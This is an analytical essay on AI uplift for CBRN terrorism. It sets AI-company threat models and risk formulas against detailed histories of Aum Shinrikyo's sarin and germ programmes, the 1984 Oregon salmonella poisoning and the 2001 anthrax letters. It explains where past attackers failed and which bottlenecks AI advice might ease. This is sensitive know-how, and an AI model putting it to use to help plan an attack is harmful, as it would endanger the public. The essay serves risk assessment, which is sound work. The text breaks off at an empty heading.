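# Are terrorists capable of using dangerous knowledge? The historical record and estimates of AI uplift

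## What a threat model assumes about the attacker

Terrorists have occasionally tried to kill large numbers of people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but have very rarely succeeded. Since about 2023, AI companies and governments have asked whether AI systems could change that by spreading dangerous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone cause mass harm if they understood it and acted on it. Both conditions depend on the person, so an estimate of the danger must account for who that person is and how many such people there are.

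A threat model is a stated account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how harm would follow. AI companies use threat models to decide which abilities to test for in a new system and how strictly to guard it. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a fairly typical one. The attacker is a novice, a person without specialist training in the task at hand, who probably has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. Karnofsky would have a company tighten its safeguards once an AI model could give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He specifies the attacker's money and time, and assumes the attacker is determined.

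### Three claims about one person

Most threat models assume a rational, capable and malicious attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a policy passage in which Meta aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries". Such phrases combine three claims that can be true or false separately: the attacker wants to kill a great many people, he chooses means suited to that end, and he can carry them out.

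Intent is the wish to cause a given kind of harm, strong enough to lead to a real attempt and not just fantasies or idle threats. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research institute GovAI, draws the line at roughly a month of effort towards the weapon. Analysts must also choose how many deaths count as "mass", and even a single company can use different thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written a year later to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, more than 50 deaths from a single incident are enough, so an attacker who hopes to kill sixty people counts only under the later document.

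"Rational" here describes only the attacker's choice of means: he picks the tool most likely to achieve what he wants. An attacker who is rational in this sense might reject biological weapons because they don't serve his aim. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* notes that someone who uses a virus as a weapon can't time it or aim it, and can hardly protect his own people without revealing his plans. These are defects for someone with a political aim. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei considers someone who simply wants to kill as many people as possible, and thinks this aim does point towards biological weapons. We therefore need to know what an attacker wants before we can judge whether he has chosen his means well.

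Capability covers the skill, money, materials, time and self-control needed to complete an attempt. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain from practice and from other people because written instructions do not fully convey it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites state weapons programmes and terrorist plots as evidence that knowledge and information alone are not enough. Self-control is easy to overlook because it is not technical. Righetti treats it as a separate quantity, perseverance, reasoning that a person who tries again after a failure is more likely to succeed than one who stops.

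An invented case shows how some of the claims can be true of a person while others are false. A bookkeeper, humiliated by his dismissal, decides to kill as many strangers as he can and puts his savings and evenings into the plan. He picks a weapon from a film because it frightened him, though it would kill few people even in expert hands. After five weeks the work bores him, and he tells his brother, who calls the police. His sister, a chemist with access to a laboratory, has the skill to carry out an attack but doesn't want to hurt anyone.

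If an AI system had answered all of the bookkeeper's technical questions, he would have better understood a weapon that was still a poor choice, and he would have been no more patient or discreet. The outcome might have been different if the conversations had also led him to choose differently or kept him motivated through the dull weeks. A test of the system's technical answers would not have measured either of those effects.

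AI companies describe attackers mostly by their ability. Zhang, in a master's paper at Tsinghua University, collected the wording twelve AI developers use to describe attackers in their safety policies. For CBRN weapons, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" and Anthropic describes people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on a cyberattack. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Zhang argues that such gaps make test results hard to interpret or compare, and proposes that developers state six attributes in advance: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. All six concern capability, and none covers whether the attacker wants mass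 death or would choose the weapon in question.

### Risk as a product

Analysts often write the risk as a multiplication. In its simplest form:

*expected harm per year = people in the group × share who try in a year × share of attempts that succeed × harm per success*

Righetti's model is a longer version of the same product, built for epidemics that a lone actor might start. A lone actor is a person or very small cell that attacks without direction from an organisation or state.

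In a hypothetical group of ten million people, one in a million attempts an attack each year, which makes ten attempts. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. But about nine years in ten would pass without a successful attack, and most of the others would bring 1,000 deaths at once. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller model, borrowed from insurance, in which both the number of events and the loss from each vary at random. Multiplying the figures above gives only the average of such a process.

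AI could change each of the factors. By lowering costs, it could increase the number of people with the means to try. It could raise the share who try by drawing more attention to a type of weapon or by keeping people motivated who would otherwise stop; Righetti notes both possibilities. It could raise the share who succeed by coaching people in laboratory work or planning, and it could increase the harm by helping someone identify a more dangerous agent. Some effects might reduce the risk, for instance if a company monitoring conversations exposed a plot that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

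Tripling any one factor triples the total, provided that the change applies to everyone who tries. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the company's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In the invented case, a tripling would raise expected deaths from 100 a year to 300 if all ten would-be attackers chose a weapon that AI helps with. If only one did and the other nine went on as before, expected deaths would rise to 120. The result therefore depends mostly on the attackers' choice of weapon, which the simple formula does not separate from "share who try".

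### Uplift, and what it is measured against

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm with AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise have used. The comparison matters because would-be attackers already have search engines and textbooks. If five novices in a hundred would finish a task with a search engine, and eight in a hundred with an AI model, the model accounts for three of the eight. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes this idea as a criterion called "net new". A harm meets it only if the same attacker could not already cause it, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. In 2026, OpenAI kept 2021, which was before ChatGPT's release, as the baseline for novices.

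When the baseline is fixed at 2021, a new model will show uplift even if it teaches a novice no more than last year's models did. Its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what people can already get, may be close to zero. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so studies with different baselines cannot be compared directly.

In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, researchers would instruct determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise to make and release a weapon, let some of them use the AI model, and compare their success with that of a control group. Nobody could run such an experiment, so he suggests harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work. Even the ideal experiment would measure only ability, because the researchers would assign participants both the attack and the weapon. An analyst would have to estimate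 from other evidence how likely people are to want to attack and to choose that weapon before turning the result into a number of attacks or deaths.

### People with the skill and people with the wish

The case for worrying about novices rests on an argument associated with Karnofsky. It starts from the premise that a person with the right expertise could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, though he acknowledges that experts dispute this for biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and even fewer would also want to use it to make weapons. Karnofsky then supposes that an expert could guide a novice remotely through dedicated, interactive advice. If so, an AI model that could fill the expert's role would make such guidance available to anyone determined enough to ask, and the public would no longer be protected by the scarcity of people with both the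 expertise and the intent.

Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people are capable of assembling a known influenza virus, a figure he attributes to the more worried side of the debate. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million seriously wants to cause an epidemic, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. If that desire were as common among the skilled as among everyone else, the expected number of people with both the skill and the desire would be 0.03. An AI adviser that worked perfectly for everyone would push that number towards 8,000.

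"Perfectly for everyone" is a strong assumption, since the 8,000 would include many people like the bookkeeper. The assumption that skill and intent are unrelated is also open to dispute. Amodei suspects that they are negatively correlated: a person able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. If so, the natural overlap is below 0.03, and AI would break a correlation that has kept people safe. Righetti instead estimates a higher rate of attempts at making a virus among trained biologists than among people without the training, which would make sense if people choose methods they know. The two views are compatible, because a biologist could be less likely than average to want mass death but more likely than average to think of using a virus.

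Amodei also considers what he thinks is the best objection to his position, that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable and may lack the patience for months of careful work, even with an AI system guiding each step. He answers that ideologically driven terrorists have shown such patience, and that a motive of this kind, however rare, "only has to materialize once". This shows that the risk is not zero, but not how large it is, and he himself would bet against attacks happening as soon as they become widely possible.

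The assumption about remote guidance is the one researchers can test most directly. Karnofsky proposes letting one group of novices consult a human expert by text chat while a control group works without one. If even a human expert can't convey tacit knowledge by text, an AI model that gave equally good advice would not get a novice much further. He adds that the risk also depends on outside barriers, and that tight enough controls on key materials could stop an attacker who had excellent advice.

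In 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably could not yet fill the expert's role. A year later, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the international report also found substantial uncertainty about how much such abilities raise real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making the weapons.

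### Three readings of the past

People who agree on what past attackers did still draw different conclusions from it. Some find past failures reassuring because the weapons are hard to make and suit few purposes. Second Thoughts reports that near-term AI may change this less than many people fear.

Terrorists' past failures can also be read as evidence of a gap that AI could fill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that motivated people have rarely had the necessary expertise, and that wide access to AI could give it to them. Those who hold this view can also point to the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

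A third view is that the average attacker is irrelevant because a few unusually capable ones determine the risk. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange similarly argues, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that the field has focused on novices while the real danger comes from moderately skilled actors.

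## Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, spent about five years trying to make biological and chemical weapons. In March 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin. The cult had money, scientifically trained members and a leader who wanted mass death, so its record is a fair test of what a determined group can do. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state. He knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax letters of 2001. A base rate (how often something happened in a defined set of past cases) would therefore rest on two cases.

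Most of the evidence about the programme's inner workings comes from people who worked in it. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, several of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, began the interviews in 2008. By the second edition, in December 2012, the team had held 25 interviews with six people. Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities allowed no recording. The head of the biological programme declined to talk, so the account of his failures comes from his colleagues. The team first thought that the cult's factory had made a little sarin, but later concluded that it had made none.

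### From yoga studio to weapons programme

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later took the name Shoko Asahara. His early sermons forbade killing and promised that enough enlightened followers could avert a coming catastrophe. He then taught that only the cult's members would survive it. Finally, as Bleek recounts, he taught that they should cause it themselves.

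Aum began killing before it began its weapons programme. In 1988 a follower drowned during training, and the leaders secretly burned the body because they were applying for legal status as a religion. A few months later they strangled one of his friends, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. During the planning, Asahara asked what the strongest poison was, and his aide Hideo Murai answered botulinum, a bacterial toxin that causes paralysis. They had none, and killed the family by other means.

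In February 1990 Asahara and his senior followers stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he won 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. According to Danzig and colleagues, he had decided beforehand that defeat would be a divine sign to go ahead with destruction. Soon afterwards he told four followers to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin.

The cult could afford its weapons program because followers who took vows handed over everything they owned, and membership grew from about 4,000 in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan alone by 1995. Several leaders had scientific or medical training. Murai had studied physics and done research at a steel company, Seiichi Endo had done graduate research on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry, and Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor.

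They were also devoted to science fiction. They talked about plasma weapons and miles-wide mirrors in space that would reflect the sun's rays, and they bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium. Several members visited an archive in Serbia to read the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. Asahara took many of his ideas from animated television series. Danzig and colleagues found no strategy behind the choice of weapons, which seem to have attracted the leaders for their own sake. When one project became difficult, they often moved on to the next. The cult's intent was real, but it hardly resembled the attacker assumed in threat models, who picks the tool most likely to work.

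Aum had a way of keeping its members committed. Nakagawa took part in the Sakamoto murders and became depressed afterwards. Asahara had him shut in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where recorded sermons played day and night, and after a month he came out calm. When interviewers asked whether any of the later violence had troubled him, he said that, unfortunately, it had not. The researchers found no open resistance to the move from ordinary weapons to germs and gas. A lone actor who loses heart has no group to keep him committed, so Aum's perseverance may be a poor guide to that of individuals.

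### Attacks that nobody noticed

Between March and July 1990 the cult produced an enormous volume of liquid that it believed contained botulinum toxin, and released it 20 to 40 times. The targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Asahara had summoned his followers to a seminar on a distant island to keep them safe from the disaster he expected. About 1,000 people attended, and many of them took vows there.

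The leaders had reasons to suspect that the liquid was harmless. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa tested the liquid on mice and saw no effect of the toxin, but some of the mice died anyway, which left him uncertain.

In October 1990 the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was preparing to make chemical weapons on the land, but the cult expected a search and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Quarrels with the neighbours and the resulting court cases then took up much of the leaders' time.

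Endo restarted the biological work in 1992, this time with anthrax. In the summer of 1993 the cult sprayed its product from a building in a residential part of Tokyo and later from trucks. The equipment kept breaking down, and a member said one pump "spouted like a whale" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Neighbours complained about the stench. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

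Later genetic analysis identified the bacteria as a harmless strain. Two former leaders told the interviewers that those involved had known the strain was originally harmless but believed Endo had since made it lethal by genetic engineering, though the analysis suggests he had not. Some members doubted the material because they had accidentally inhaled it and stayed healthy, but Endo continued to blame the sprayer. Bleek reports that Asahara came to see American warnings about bioterrorism as a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

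The number of attacks depends on how the releases are grouped. Nakagawa pointed out that the 1990 releases could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, since the liquid held no working toxin. He preferred to group repeated releases of the same product against the same target. On that basis, Danzig and colleagues list six biological targets and eleven chemical ones before the subway attack, whereas the National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) counts ten chemical attacks in all. The biological success rate is zero however the attacks are counted, but the count affects how strong the evidence looks. Because the releases probably failed for much the same reasons, zero out of six is safer to use than zero out of forty.

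### Sarin

In June 1993 Murai returned from a trip to Russia, told Tsuchiya that the cult was in danger of a chemical attack, and asked him to find out how to identify the agents an enemy might use. Tsuchiya searched the literature in a university library and made a small amount of sarin within about a month of setting up his equipment. Some observers later suspected that he had a Russian method, but Danzig and colleagues found no evidence of it.

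Murai then wanted sarin on an industrial scale. Tsuchiya, by his own account, was reluctant, but the cult built a factory anyway. About 100 members worked on it, and the United Nations later estimated the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. It never produced any sarin. Nakagawa blamed Murai and another leader, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, who lacked the skill to manage such a large project and simply tried to scale up a laboratory procedure. Work at the plant stopped in December 1994 after leaks and at least one serious accident. All the sarin the cult used came from laboratory work by Tsuchiya and a few helpers.

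The cult first tried to use it in late 1993, in two failed attempts to kill the head of a rival religious organisation. Before the second attempt, Takizawa warned Murai that the truck they were preparing would catch fire. Murai overruled him, the truck caught fire, and one of the attackers survived only because he got medical treatment.

On 27 June 1994 the cult attacked the town of Matsumoto, where it expected judges to rule against it in a lawsuit. The wind carried the gas towards neighbouring homes. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people and injured about 200, according to Danzig and colleagues; the National Academies give a lower toll of five dead. The local police found weedkiller in the home of one of the victims and focused their investigation on him. That December, members used VX, another nerve agent, to kill a man they believed was a police informer, and the police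 in Osaka did not recognise the cause of death.

By then the police had found traces of sarin production in soil next to the factory. Japan had no law against making poison gas, and the police held back. When news of the traces came out on 1 January 1995, the cult rushed to destroy its stocks. In March it learned that the police were about to raid its premises. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, on 18 March Asahara ordered the subway attack of 20 March, probably to cause chaos and head off the raid.

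Tsuchiya hurriedly made a new batch of sarin, which was much weaker than the sarin used in Matsumoto. On the morning of 20 March, five members released it on trains near the police headquarters. Thirteen people died. The usual count of more than 6,000 injured consists mainly of people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only several hundred had severe physical injuries. The National Academies report that 3,227 people went to hospital, of whom 493 were admitted. Estimates of "harm per success" based on this attack could therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

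The cult might have killed many more people if it had not thrown away its purer sarin that winter. It did so out of fear of the police, and the same fear then prompted the attack.

### Why the chemists got further

When he presented the study in 2011, Danzig attributed the difference to what each kind of work requires. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to Global Security Newswire. With chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe." Tsuchiya learned most of what he needed from scientific publications. Endo read publications too, but his work also required tacit knowledge, and his training with viruses was of limited use with bacteria. Switching from one microbe to another meant starting almost from the beginning.

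Danzig and colleagues add three further reasons. Chemical engineering is a more common skill than growing microbes on a large scale, though Aum failed at both. Chemical supplies were easier to obtain than a dangerous microbe, which the cult was afraid to order in case someone traced the purchase. And a chemist can quickly find out whether he has made what he intended, whereas the cult never knew for certain what Endo had produced. This last difference may matter more than it seems to, because people can practise for years without reliable feedback and learn very little.

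Part of the gap arose because Tsuchiya was an unusually able chemist and Endo was a weak bacteriologist. With only one of each, nobody can say how much of the gap came from the men and how much from the difference between chemistry and bacteriology. Danzig's phrase "appropriately trained" also matters, because even Nakagawa, who had a medical degree, made laboratory mistakes that spoiled some of the sarin. The case therefore gives little reason to think that a novice could have followed the recipe.

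The study also includes a rule of thumb, quoted by Fox News, that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Tsuchiya's first success with chemical weapons fits it well, but Endo worked on biological weapons on and off for five years without producing one that worked.

### Tacit knowledge and organisation

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, a 2012 article in *International Security*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University offers a more general explanation for failures like Endo's. She argues that intangible factors such as skill and management determine how far a weapons programme gets, in small groups as well as in states. Her later book of the same name draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

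Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and handling, and that written instructions cannot cover everything that may go wrong. The people doing the work need specialised knowledge, which they largely get from one another, so a programme has to bring the right people together and let them share what they learn. Secrecy makes this harder, because a group in hiding can't recruit openly or consult outsiders. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), such programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however large the investment.

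Much of this fits Aum. The leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves and filled posts with trusted believers. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and fundraising success, and that rank kept his programme going despite repeated failures. Few of his colleagues could judge his work. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, as Global Security Newswire notes, and he demanded attacks at short notice. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, an article from a terrorism research consortium, likewise blames fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Nakagawa told the interviewers that everything the cult did depended on Asahara's mood.

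Aum's biological weapons were very crude and still failed, most likely at the first stage, obtaining an agent that could hurt anyone. Their failure weakens the objection that terrorists could succeed where state programmes struggled because they could settle for something much cruder than the large, reliable arsenals states wanted. The chemical programme is a better counterexample to the idea that bad organisation stops such weapons from working. It had the same secrecy, management and leader, and it killed people. Bad organisation kept the death toll down but did not prevent the attacks.

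Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024) that AI does not remove the barrier either, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. This argument is persuasive for laboratory instruments and specialised software, but less so for an assistant that answers questions in ordinary language and can help with the problems it creates. Laboratory trials with novices are a better guide to the effect of such an assistant.

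### Persistence and time

The same history can support a much more worried view. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the CNAS research, thinks that Aum's bungling contributed as much to its failures as the difficulty of the task did, and that later groups may be less inept. Danzig and colleagues stress how often the cult recovered from setbacks. It changed microbes, redesigned its equipment, turned from biological to chemical weapons and replaced a truck that had caught fire with a better one. They compare the situation to Russian roulette, in which all but one of the chambers are empty. They expect other terrorists to find a way as well, given time for trial and error.

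Nakagawa, who had an insider's knowledge, believed that the cult would have mass-produced sarin with a few more years. The claim is plausible because Tsuchiya could already make sarin and the factory had completed some of the production stages. The National Academies point out that even the amounts Aum made would normally require state backing.

A few more years would probably have helped the biological programme less. The cult kept working on its tanks and sprayers, whose failures it could see, but the main fault was probably in the bacteria. Bleek thinks the programme had several problems, any one of which was enough to make it fail. If Endo had obtained a dangerous microbe, he would probably have struggled to grow it. If he had grown it, his colleagues would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude methods would have made few other people ill.

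A broad adviser who is only moderately useful could do more for a group like Aum than a specialist with a perfect answer to one problem, provided that advice can improve every stage of the project. Suppose a project has four stages and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, independently of the others. Its chance of success is 1 in 10,000. An adviser who solves one stage completely raises that to 1 in 1,000, while one who triples the chance at every stage raises it to about 1 in 120.

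How much time Aum had also depended on the police. Danzig and colleagues describe their pursuit of the cult as remarkably lax, yet even sporadic attention interrupted its work several times. A reviewer of *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a 2025 book by the former police chief Takashi Kakimi, regrets that the authorities did not raid the cult in November 1994, when they first understood what was happening. A group as patient as Aum may have far fewer years to work if the police are more alert.

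### What better advice could have changed

A knowledgeable adviser could have told the leaders that Endo was the wrong person for his job, that their evidence suggested their product was harmless, and that the factory was beyond their abilities. He might have persuaded them to abandon the biological programme, saving them about three years. That could have been the most dangerous advice, because the group's members wanted mass death and did not much care how they caused it. A test of an adviser's biological knowledge would not detect this risk.

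Secrecy was also a problem, because Aum could not ask an outside expert for a second opinion without risking exposure. An AI model might have given one with less risk, although the company running it might have noticed the questions.

Advice would have done less to prevent other failures. Explanations could have given Endo a better idea of what to do, but not the skill that comes from practice. They would not have supplied a microbe that he was afraid to order, or stopped the police from visiting. An adviser also could not have kept Asahara's aims steady or controlled the wind at Matsumoto, though he might have warned that it could turn.

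The cult also ignored some good advice from its own members. Takizawa, for example, was right about the truck. In April 1994, Tsuchiya complained to Murai that the others were using an inferior method, which Nakagawa had devised and Takizawa supported. Tsuchiya thought neither of them understood chemistry. Murai scolded him severely, and Tsuchiya had to use the method because he ranked below Nakagawa and Takizawa.

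## Attackers with laboratory training: Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001

Aum's germ releases made nobody ill, but two biological attacks in the United States did make people ill, one in Oregon in 1984 and the other using anthrax letters in 2001. Both apparently involved trained professionals who worked in laboratories that routinely handled bacteria. Neither attack looks like an attempt to kill as many people as possible.

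### An election in Wasco County

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, Oregon, as their new headquarters. They incorporated part of it as a city, but a court challenge to the charter limited new building. Members believed that the election of county commissioners on 6 November 1984 would affect what they could build. Török, Tauxe and colleagues (1997) recount in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* that members later testified to a plan to make people in the county seat, The Dalles, too ill to vote. In September they tested the plan by contaminating restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning.

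The trial run made at least 751 people ill, in a town of 10,500 that also served travellers on a nearby motorway. At least 45 went to hospital, and nobody died. The attackers had been frustrated that their first attempts caused too little illness, but they kept going. Among patients whose date of illness is known, 88 fell ill in the first wave and 586 in the second.

The trained person was Ma Anand Puja, a nurse from the Philippines. According to the University of Oregon's *Apocalypse Here*, she ran the commune's medical corporation and its bioterrorism programme. History News Network's *Has Any American City Ever Faced Biological Warfare?* says she was the one accused of growing the bacteria. Clinic records indicated that the commune's laboratory had bought the strain from a commercial supplier before the outbreak.

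It is not clear how much her training mattered. Török and colleagues thought the work needed only simple equipment and skills, and doubted that any regulation of sales could have prevented the attack. The clinic's contribution is clearer, since it gave the attackers a staffed laboratory and an ordinary reason to own bacteria.

### Why it took a year to find the source

Public health investigators suspected the salad bars within days, and the local health department closed all of them on 25 September. The investigators considered sabotage early on but rejected it, because nobody had claimed responsibility or made a demand and they found no employee with a grudge. The election was still weeks away, and they did not consider that the attack might be a rehearsal. The contamination had evidently happened repeatedly, whereas they expected a saboteur to strike once and not risk coming back. They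 also knew of no politically motivated case like it.

Some residents suspected the commune, but they had no hard evidence. The truth came out about a year later through quarrels inside the group. Rajneesh accused some of his lieutenants, called for a government investigation and soon left for India, according to the Oxford University Press blog (2009). In October 1985, investigators searching the commune found a vial of salmonella that matched the outbreak strain. Two members pleaded guilty to conspiring to tamper with consumer products and were each sentenced to four and a half years.

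The attackers planned to keep the poisoning secret, since an attack meant to lower turnout works best if people mistake it for ordinary food poisoning. W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University writes in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, revised 2001) that virtually all bioterrorists try to hide their use of a biological agent, often because success depends on the outbreak seeming natural. A count of known attacks may therefore miss some that worked. Investigators might never have solved the Oregon case if the commune had stayed united.

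### The letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores from a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey. Investigators recovered four of them, addressed to the NBC presenter Tom Brokaw, the editor of the *New York Post*, and Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another probably went to a media company in Florida, where a photo editor became the first person to die. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that the letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The others who died were two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose post had probably picked up spores from other mail.

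The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service spent seven years on the case and concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the army's biodefence institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Genetic tests had pointed to a flask of spores that Ivins had created and maintained. He had been alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not give investigators a good reason. Investigators say they ruled out everyone else with access to the spores. An earlier person of interest, Steven Hatfill, turned out never to have had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

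Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. By the summer of 2001, new batches of the military's anthrax vaccine were failing potency tests, critics were blaming it for illnesses among Gulf War veterans, and his managers were considering moving him to a different disease. After the attacks, his field became important again, and he received an award for his work on anthrax. The Department of Justice treats the professional crisis before the attacks as his motive. Good Morning America reported that a court-ordered panel that studied his psychiatric records named revenge and redemption as his motives.

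### How far the science supported the FBI

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to check its laboratory work. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The committee was less certain than the Department of Justice about the link to Ivins's flask. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently, and the FBI had not explored that possibility rigorously. The committee also thought the department had overstated the genetic evidence that Ivins had submitted a misleading sample to investigators.

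Late in its work, the committee learned of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme, and it asked for a fuller review of that evidence. Its chair, Alice Gast, described the scientific case against Ivins as "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011).

The committee did not review the detective work and took no position on Ivins's guilt. In the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, the FBI replied that it had always relied on the investigation as a whole. The psychiatric panel had read both the FBI's investigative documents and the medical records, and it found the case persuasive, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011). Ivins probably sent the letters, but the evidence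 that distinguishes him from others with access is mostly circumstantial.

Some conclusions about capability do not depend on his guilt. The Ames strain came from a dead cow in Texas in 1981, and the Department of Justice says no other natural outbreak of it has ever been recorded. The sender therefore almost certainly got the spores, or the bacteria to grow them from, through a laboratory.

The sender's skill is harder to establish. One army microbiologist could name only about a dozen researchers who might have had both the ability and the equipment to make such pure spores. But the National Research Council could reach no significant conclusion about the skill required, because nobody knows how the sender prepared the material. It estimated that the work could have taken anywhere from days to months. If Ivins was the sender, his expertise does not prove that the attack required an expert.

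### Training and access

Neither attack seems to have depended on published information. The Oregon group had a nurse and a clinic. Ivins had decades of practice, the spores, the equipment, a vaccination against anthrax and a job that explained his presence in the lab. On a feedback form for a two-day equipment course in 1996, he listed the practical knowledge it taught as its strength, which roughly fits the literature on tacit knowledge.

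Training has to fit the task, as Aum found when it gave its bacteria to a man who had studied viruses. Access to harmful bacteria may be even more important. Both sets of attackers began with bacteria that could make people ill, so they avoided the stage at which Aum's biological programme most likely failed.

Ivins's case also complicates Amodei's suggestion that people with the skill to cause a plague have too much to lose. He was highly educated and had a long career, but if the Department of Justice is right about his motive, he attacked because that career was under threat.

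### Limited aims

The Oregon attackers wanted people to stay at home on one particular day. Killing people would not have served that aim better than giving them stomach cramps, and might have drawn far more police attention.

The purpose of the letters is less obvious. The first two included advice to take penicillin, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to kill. The next two contained the words "you die now" and exceptionally pure spores, so the sender was at least willing to kill. But all four announced the danger in writing. An early assessment published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described the attacks as small in scale and apparently meant to frighten. It dates from before anyone had publicly named Ivins, so his supposed motive cannot have influenced it. If he did want to revive interest in anthrax vaccines, a national scare would have been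 enough to achieve that.

The letters frightened far more people than they killed. About 10,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and a mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005. An estimate of harm that counts only deaths would leave out most of the letters' effects.

In his survey of cases through 2000, Carus found many people who wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the capability. The anthrax letters came from someone who had the capability but did not want mass casualties. The Oregon attack and the letters fit a pattern in which skill and the desire to kill many people rarely occur together, but two attacks are too few to establish it.

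### Could a model replace the training?

An excellent AI adviser could have explained the science to a determined novice in 2001 and helped him interpret failed experiments. Righetti calls a future system that does this well enough an "AI Lab Coach" and expects it to pass on some of what people now learn from mentors. Without Ivins's career, the novice would still have had to practise. He would also have lacked the flask, the secure laboratory and the vaccination, and he would have had no innocent explanation for what he was doing.

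An AI model would also have added little in Oregon, but for a different reason. If Török and colleagues are right that the work was simple, the commune lacked little knowledge that a model could have supplied. Uplift is likely to be greatest for tasks that are hard to learn but don't require restricted materials or facilities. Righetti's own scenario is closer to such a task because the attacker builds a virus instead of taking one from a laboratory, though the attacker would still have to obtain the materials.

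### Do insiders gain less?

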